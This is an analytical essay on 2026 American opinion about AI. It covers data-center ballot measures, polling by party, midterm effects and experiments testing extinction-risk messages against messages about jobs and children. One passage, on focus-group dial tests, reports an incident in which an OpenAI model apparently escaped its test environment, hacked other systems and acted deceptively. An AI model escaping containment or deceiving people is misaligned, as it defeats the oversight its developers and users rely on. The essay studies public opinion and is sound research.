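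Most of the difference comes from Maine, where Ballotpedia counts three moratoriums and Lundry counts seven, which explains four of Lundry's six extra measures. O'Connor (2026), in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, counts eight towns, one of which, North Berwick, adopted a permanent ban. That ban may be a fifth extra measure, since Ballotpedia's full bans are all in California, Florida and Ohio.

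The rest may depend on what counts as a data center measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker Lundry built, includes only questions about data centers and rules written to stop a data center. Ballotpedia's list apparently includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, which Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) mentions among the 41.

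The day after the election, Reason reported 41 measures and two losses for the restricting side. The second loss may have been a close race that was still being counted. Restriction won Sprigg Township, Ohio, with only 53% of 627 ballots. The tracker's results are uncertified and could change slightly. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion that restriction won nearly everywhere it was on the ballot.

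### Concrete questions, bigger majorities

Support for restriction varied with the kind of measure. Lundry gives these averages:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers at all (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
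| A procedure, without mentioning data centers | 5 | 51% |
| A bond from developers who want a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture, and that the vote is close when the question is about a procedure. Support for restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the other nine. Without Harwood, the second average would be about 69%.

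The table supports the point about procedures better than it supports a steady rise as measures become more concrete. Advisory questions, which name no project, did slightly better than votes on actual projects. Different towns also voted on different measures, and residents of a town with a project on its ballot may have been angrier to begin with. Some people who oppose data centers may also object to a procedure for other reasons. For example, Sprigg Township could get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant only by adopting zoning, which also restricts what neighbors can do with their land. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% backed a public vote on any project that used more than 50 acres, whatever its purpose.

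A Stockton University poll avoids some of these problems by comparing opinions of data centers at three distances. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town. This is better evidence that opposition grows as a data center comes closer, because it doesn't rely on comparing towns with different histories.

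The pattern also appears among people who like AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

### How quickly acceptance fell

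The local results would have been hard to predict a year earlier. A September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap found 44% in favor of data center construction and 42% against, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The best measure of the change comes from Navigator Research, which asked about local data centers twice. In December 2025, it surveyed 1,000 registered voters and did 100 additional interviews, and 32% opposed a data center in their community. By September 2026, Boudreau reports, 58% did, and strong opposition had risen from 17% to 36%. The share who considered data centers bad for the country rose from 18% to 41%.

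Polls by different firms don't show a single trend. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a Gallup report (Jones, 2026), found that in May seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. The same month, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 49% of registered voters favored a data center in their community and 40% opposed one. Gallup's question specified an AI data center, which may have increased opposition, but a difference that large probably has other causes as well.

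The exit poll's 76% also looks like a bigger jump in opposition than it was. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and 25% did. Among those who took a side, about 81% were opposed. If exit pollsters offered only "support" and "oppose", voters in November may have been no more opposed than adults were in summer.

### Opposition in both parties

Most Republicans oppose local data centers, and even more Democrats do. The table combines the exit poll results that Lundry reports for CBS with three earlier surveys, including one from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

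| Survey | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 61% | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Talking Points Memo (University of Massachusetts), Aug. 2026 | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| Boudreau (Navigator), Sept. 2026 | 58% | 63% | 56% | 53% |
| Lundry (CBS exit poll), Nov. 2026 | 76% | 87% | 78% | 62% |

The gap between the parties ranges from 10 to 25 points and may have widened over the year. Long and Blaeser (2026) report in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that attitudes became more negative and more polarized in the six months to July. But Navigator found a smaller gap in September than Annenberg did in early summer, so differences between pollsters could account for some of the variation.

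Opposition to local data centers had limited effect on which candidates Republicans voted for. CBS reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. A local measure let them vote against a data center while still supporting their party.

### Power bills, AI or the place itself

Researchers and commentators disagree about what voters were rejecting. Lundry thinks it was the cost of living, since people can't vote down grocery prices but can vote down a data center that they expect to raise their power bill. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harm from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Costs also ranked first in Navigator's September poll, in which 44% were concerned that data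 centers use too much energy and raise utility costs, and 38% were concerned about water. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to increase their bill.

Brookings agrees that bills matter but also sees data centers as a "convenient proxy" for wider fears about AI, such as losing jobs and having no say over the technology. Technology companies largely control how AI spreads, so people can do little about it directly, but data centers need local permits, which opponents can fight. On this view, some people who voted against data centers did so because they opposed AI more broadly.

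Annenberg's results are evidence against that theory. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed about the same. That alone isn't decisive, because people could have been uneasy about AI all along and only recently found a way to express it. The comparison between users and non-users of AI is stronger evidence. Of those who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed data centers at similar rates, 64% and 60%. If that opposition were mostly a proxy for views about AI, heavy users should be much less opposed than non-users.

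The theory that voters were acting on their electricity bills also has a weakness. A data center in the next town can raise prices on the same grid, so a ban within the town limits offers little protection. If bills were the main reason, New Jersey voters should have opposed data centers elsewhere in the state about as much as one in their own town, but the difference was 13 points. Some may believe that only a nearby data center affects their bill, but many are probably also thinking of noise, water, land and the look of the place.

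The reasons respondents gave support this. In the August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, 28% gave environmental reasons for opposing a local data center and 15% mentioned their quality of life. One worried that a data center would drain the region's water. Resentment at how officials make decisions may be another motive. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

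The evidence best supports a mix of motives, with bills first and AI a smaller part. TrueDot's 15% for AI harms is still about two-thirds of its share for bills. To separate the motives, a pollster could describe a building of the same size and power use to two random groups, calling it an AI data center for one and a factory for the other. If the groups opposed it almost equally, AI would have little to do with the opposition.

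### Did data centers change who won?

Several Democrats who ran against data centers won important races. Sherrod Brown, whose ads called Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", beat him by about five points. Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas after promising to halt new approvals. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

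These victories are weak evidence about data centers as a campaign issue, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. A better test is to compare Democrats who emphasized data centers with those who didn't. Those who did tended to do worse, according to an analysis of advertising that Dave Vorland posted on X and Reason describes. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties also told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

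Reason replies that almost every candidate had turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't stand out by doing so. Some evidence supports this. By August, Abbott had endorsed an audit of data center development, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had tightened the rules after his Republican opponent criticized him for being too friendly to tech firms. Brookings cites a Washington Post analysis which found that Republican candidates' online posts were more negative about data centers than Democratic candidates' posts were.

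But the reply makes it harder to argue, as Reason also does, that voters punished Republicans over the issue. Voters would have had to punish Republican candidates for the position of President Trump, whom Reason calls perhaps the only national politician to praise data centers. If both parties' candidates took the same position, voters could have changed what candidates promised without changing which party won.

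Another problem with the advertising analysis is that candidates don't choose their ads at random. If Democrats used data center ads mostly in difficult races, the candidates who ran them would have done worse on average even if every ad had helped. A fair comparison would have to account for each district's past voting and each campaign's spending.

Other evidence of an effect on the result is no stronger. CBS says that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed anyone's vote. Talking Points Memo's headline says that the backlash helped Democrats win, but the article, by University of Massachusetts researchers, says only that Republicans' ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to their losses. The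 researchers' August survey measured opposition to data centers, so it can't show why people voted as they did in November.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to a Hart Research poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power. Voters may prefer a party's position on an issue and still vote for other reasons, especially if they already favored that party. In May, Napolitan News Service asked voters to choose between a candidate who wanted to ban new data centers and one who wanted to build them, and they split almost evenly, 41% to 42%. Opinion moved against data centers after that, so the result might have been different by November.

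Even a small number of people who vote on data centers could decide a close race. If 3% of Ohio's voters had switched from Husted to Brown over the issue, Brown's margin would have grown by 6 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That is more than the margin of victory. If two-thirds of that 3% would have voted for Brown anyway, the effect would have been only 2 points. No published figure shows which case is closer to the truth.

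### Towns that chose to vote

Restriction won 46 of 47 measures, but the towns that voted are not a representative sample of American towns. Of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia knew about in September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizen petitions, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). Residents who are content with their town's data center have little reason to petition against it. The sample is also small, since the 260,000 votes equal about 0.2% of the roughly 110 million that Americans cast in the 2022 midterms.

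Despite this selection, the voters in these towns don't seem to have been unusually hostile to data centers. They voted 73% for restriction, slightly below the 76% of voters nationwide who opposed a data center in their own community. The questions differ, and some people who dislike data centers may object to a particular ban or zoning rule. Still, based on the national polls, many other places would probably vote the same way. The AP Voter Poll found majorities opposed in both Republican and Democratic states.

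The votes add to what polls show because many of them had legal consequences. Ashville's voters gave up an actual project and whatever jobs and tax revenue it would have brought. Wilmington's had less to lose, since the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. But advisory votes aren't binding, and a town gives up almost nothing by banning data centers if no company wants to build one there. Dover-Foxcroft, Maine, for example, was considering a six-month ban in September even though a company was unlikely to build a data center there (O'Connor 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*).

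Counting only ballot measures also misses places where officials acted without a public vote. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums when its 21 measures came up (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

A statewide vote would be a better test, because it would include towns where nobody had asked for a vote. A group in Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment against large data centers on the ballot in 2027. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that record turnout has made it harder to get the amendment on the ballot, because the number of signatures required depends on how many people voted for governor. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, which is a milder measure than a permanent amendment.

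### Where extinction was missing

None of the widely reported results from the NBC, CBS, AP and TrueDot surveys measures fear of human extinction. TrueDot's 15% for AI harms comes closest, but respondents who gave that answer could just as well have meant job loss or deepfakes, and the question was about their worries over data centers. NBC combined AI and data centers in one item, which voters could have called crucial because they feared extinction or because noise from a data center's cooling fans kept them awake.

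Brookings writes that AI has become "an existential threat for many individuals", but it is referring to lost jobs and people being left behind, not human extinction. In The Argument's spring survey, 27% of registered voters thought extinction was likely, so its absence from the election results doesn't mean that voters had stopped worrying about it.

The local measures gave those voters little way to act on their concern either. They could vote to keep a data center out of their town, but the company could build it elsewhere and train the same AI there. Someone worried about power bills, water or noise could at least hope a local ban would help.

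## Experiments that vary the message

A common criticism of extinction warnings is that they distract people from the harms AI is already doing. Polls can't show whether this happens. In YouGov's survey on technology, most people who worried about the end of the human race also worried about misinformation, but some people may worry about everything. The survey can't show how much they would have worried about misinformation if nobody had mentioned extinction to them.

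An experiment can test much more directly whether a message changes people's views. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group something different to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should be alike on average beforehand, so a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to what they read. TrueDot used the same logic when it asked random halves of its sample different versions of a question about data centers.

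### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested the criticism. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21, and 4,800 Americans on June 13. They all came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The samples were balanced by ideology and gender, but that doesn't make them representative of either country.

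Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered dangers it poses today, and the third's described its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news, and the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

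Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this "capability" question could mix up likelihood and impact, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

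The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment, three or four would look significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
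|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
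| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step and the others didn't move. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, but only one is clearly larger than chance would produce. If anything, reading about extinction seems to make AI look slightly more dangerous in general.

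The one negative estimate is what critics would predict, because reading about the end of humanity may make a biased hiring program seem less important. However, the larger third study did not replicate the effect. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P value suggests that the true effect in that study lay between a drop of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. The average of the two studies is a drop of about 0.15 points. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but it would leave people almost as worried about present harms as before.

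In the third study, participants still thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than present harm, and less capable of it, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had found that voters expected existential harms to have a greater impact than present ones. Hoes and Gilardi's ten-point scale may have hidden such a difference by limiting how high participants could rate extinction.

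### Competition for hearings and money

These experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make a person worry less about present harms, at least in the short run. Participants read five headlines only once, and someone who hears about extinction every week for years might react differently.

The criticism also applies to institutions. A parent can worry about both extinction and her son's chatbot, but a Senate committee with one free afternoon can hold a hearing on only one of them, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. Hoes and Gilardi mention the long-standing concern that misguided fears about AI divert resources, but their experiments can't test it. Testing it would require comparing records of hearings, news coverage and grants from before and after extinction warnings became prominent. The comparison could show that concrete harms received less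 attention or more. For example, a frightening warning might persuade a committee to hold its first hearing on AI, where members then spend most of their time on deepfakes.

The article also describes the effect in only one direction and doesn't report whether headlines about present harms made people less concerned about extinction. This matters to a campaigner who fears extinction but plans to talk only about jobs, because that message might not change people's concern about extinction, or might even reduce it.

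### Eighteen messages in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction), and surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025.

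The test was a maxdiff experiment, the method Blue Rose used to rank national issues. Respondents saw four randomly selected messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so the average respondent saw each message a little more than three times. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scored about zero.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored very well and varied least, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less for them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

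Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that was good until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

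Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" is a little too strong. Inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, and even people without children ranked the children's theme second. That fits Annenberg's finding that worry about children's safety extends beyond the ages at which people usually have children at home.

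The test was a forced choice, so it ranks the messages without showing whether they work. Some theme would finish last even if all six were persuasive. The experiment also lacked a control group that read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they call existential risk messaging "ineffective". They showed only that people found it less compelling than messages about jobs.

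No one in the experiment signed a petition or contacted a representative, either. Participants in the paper's focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be harder to turn into a campaign than its score suggests.

All four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State or the Centre for Future Generations, organizations that try to influence policy or public opinion. They consider extinction a real danger, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to come last. But they argue for starting with everyday harms, and the result supports that strategy.

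### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI seems unrealistic to them. They also engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers add that stories about children do well because people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples.

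The experiment tested none of these explanations. They come from research on other subjects, including cancer care and advertising, and the paper states that applying them to AI is an inference. The message test measured which themes people chose, and different causes could have produced the same ranking.

The paper's other evidence comes from Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction" between 2021 and 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" both rose in August 2025, the former sharply, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. This fits the idea that people respond to vivid stories they can relate to, but they may also have searched because the death and the lawsuit that followed were in the news.

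Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although they too bring mass death to mind. The paper also cites *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilizing the public, and attributes this to many viewers still remembering the Second World War. That supports the idea that people need a personal connection, but if people avoid reminders of death, it is hard to see why these viewers didn't turn away. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also made readers rate AI as more dangerous, which should not have happened if readers routinely dismissed such reminders.

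A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common objection was that other priorities were more important, which 36% mentioned, often citing climate change.

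People may avoid thinking about death without being aware of it, so their stated reasons can't rule this out. Researchers could test the role of personal connection more directly by randomly assigning people to read one of two versions of the same extinction message, one about humanity and one about the reader's own family. If the family version raised much more concern, personal connection would be a good explanation, and avoidance of death would look like an even weaker one.

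### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines convey little of the argument that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in full in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On March 11, 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented it to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

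*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 people whose anonymous answers to the same questions before and after the event could be matched. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

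The change depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the talk may have affected the answers, for example by making people realize how little they had known.

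The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 57% already put the probability at 40% or higher, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the event, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who dismiss the subject rarely attend such events, so the study shows little about how they would respond.

The study also had no comparison group, such as people surveyed before and after a lecture on another topic. After an hour on the subject, some people may have raised their estimate because they sensed which answer the event called for, although the anonymous survey would have reduced that pressure. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the average increase is too high. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Still, nine out of 15 newcomers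 is a noticeable share, and it suggests that some people take the argument seriously once they hear it at length.

### Tests by people who want to warn the public

Several groups that want the public to hear about extinction have published their own results. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page from AIGSI × AISGF, describes a chatbot that argues AI might kill everyone. Users rated how much it had changed their minds on a scale from 0 to 10, and the page reports that on average they moved "nearly halfway" to a complete change. It also reports that about 5% of people who saw its long-form advertisements clicked on them, compared with a benchmark of 0.2 to 0.6% on Reddit.

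A click shows that an advertisement made someone curious, but it is weak evidence of persuasion. The chatbot's ratings come only from people who chose to talk to it and to answer afterwards. They also had to judge how much their own minds had changed, which people do poorly. A pilot study by Wilson has a similar weakness. After reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but they could guess what answer the author hoped for. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by comparing people who had read the headlines with people who hadn't, without asking anyone whether they had changed their mind.

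View counts are an even poorer measure of opinion. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Millions of people will evidently watch a video that discusses extinction if it comes from someone they already follow, but it is unknown whether it worries them afterwards.

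A more informative test suggests that the problem may lie partly in the evidence campaigners choose. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down as they listened, to show how they responded to each part of a message. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, they heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

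In the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious writes that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made later dangers seem plausible.

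The memo gives no figures, and the incident wasn't the only change between rounds. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Still, the finding fits the idea that people judge a danger by the examples they can think of, and it points to a way of talking about catastrophe that Trippenbach and colleagues may not have tested fairly.

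The second-round script also began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to the incident and finally to catastrophe. A campaign may therefore be able to raise both present harms and extinction. But Engagious didn't report a comparison with a script that went straight to catastrophe, so the opening's effect is unknown.

People may support safety rules without worrying about catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious described, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

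### Messages about jobs and children

Jobs and children did best in the maxdiff test, but other experiments raise doubts about how effective those themes would be in a campaign. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Randomly assigned groups read a statement from an invented politician that AI and automation would be good for the economy, bad for it, or both. The control group read no statement.

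The pessimistic statement, a warning about fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. It also raised the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. It had no significant effect on the share who said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI, but the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that share by about 3 points, from 45%.

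Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but only two of their three statements had that effect. The third, a warning about jobs, had no effect on mobilization. The experiment still matters for campaigners because it shows that a message can change what people want from politicians without making them more willing to act.

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they got a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not trace signatures back to the statements people had read, so the effects above are on what people said they would do. When they surveyed 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared. Kestin and Soares report no later survey, so any change in the Harvard audience's views could also have disappeared.

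Blue Rose Research measured support for a party instead. It analyzed experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that populist videos about AI and jobs increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promises a guaranteed new job to anyone who loses one. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF objects that employment research has produced no estimate close to 75%, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation".

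ITIF, a technology policy think tank, reasonably objects that the 75% figure is exaggerated. A truthful version might have less effect, but the objection doesn't show that the experiments were wrong about the videos' effect, since an exaggerated claim can still change what viewers say. The example also combines a frightening forecast with an offer of income, health care and housing, and viewers may have liked the offer more than they feared the forecast.

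In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws. They told each respondent about a candidate, randomly assigning the candidate's party (Democratic or Republican) and one of three positions on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. None of the positions concerned extinction. Both Trump voters and Harris voters supported making AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about changing their vote "should be taken with a grain of salt".

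Another of their questions, about when AI companies should face major fines or penalties, comes closer to a comparison with catastrophic risks. Of respondents, 70% supported penalties if an AI convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if one goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. Support was therefore about as high for an out-of-control AI as for harm to a child when the question included a particular event and someone to hold responsible, although a blackout is far less severe than extinction.

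### Whether the experiments conflict

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction is the least compelling theme. These results are compatible. Suppose that an extinction message worries 20 of every 100 readers who weren't worried before, and a message about jobs worries 40. Hoes and Gilardi's design would show that the extinction message raises concern, because it compares readers with people who read nothing. In a maxdiff test, the same message would rank below the one about jobs, because the test compares messages with each other.

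Both teams also found present harms ahead of extinction, but people draw different advice from their studies. Those who want to warn the public about extinction can cite Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that such warnings do little to reduce concern about other harms. The results from Trippenbach and colleagues favor jobs or children as the topic for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement and has no preference among the harms.

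Neither experiment shows which message gets people to act. Hoes and Gilardi included petition questions, but their article gives no results for them. A better test would randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, one about extinction, both or neither, and then count how many in each group signed a petition or attended a meeting. If about 3% of people act, as in the Change.org experiment, researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group, or over 20,000 in all, to reliably detect whether a message raised that share to 4%.

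## What people are willing to do, and what they have done

Agreeing with a policy in a survey is the easiest thing a person can do about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. Given four opinions about what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

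Other polls found somewhat less support for a slower pace. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% called the pace about right, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In a third survey that month, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Differences between the questions probably explain some of the spread. AP-NORC asked people to judge the speed of AI development, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and included safety as a reason in one of the answers.

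Stopping AI development is less popular than slowing it down, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same preference from its September poll. Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost everything. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building it.

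People can want AI to slow down without fearing extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was lost jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. About 8 in 10 adults in the related poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

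None of these answers requires the respondent to do or give up anything. Dana, the bookkeeper, can support safety standards in a few seconds without having to pay for them or attend a meeting. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower development, but for most respondents this was a benefit, since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. Any burden would also fall first on AI companies, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

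Support for safety standards might shrink if they made a chatbot subscription cost more or delayed a new cancer drug by a year, just as support for a local data center shrank when POLITICO's poll added $5 to the monthly power bill. Support measured without such trade-offs still matters to a legislator. She can learn from it that few voters would object to a safety bill, but not whether anyone would notice if she voted against one.

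### What people say they would do

Stated intentions are slightly better evidence, but they can greatly overstate what people will do. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign, and about 3% did.

Voting intentions are also hard to interpret. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes a poll in which campaign money from the AI industry was worse for a candidate's image than money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. But a voter can dislike a donation and still prefer the candidate who took it, just as most Republicans who opposed local data centers still voted Republican in November. Voters who want to punish someone over AI may not know whom to vote for instead. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

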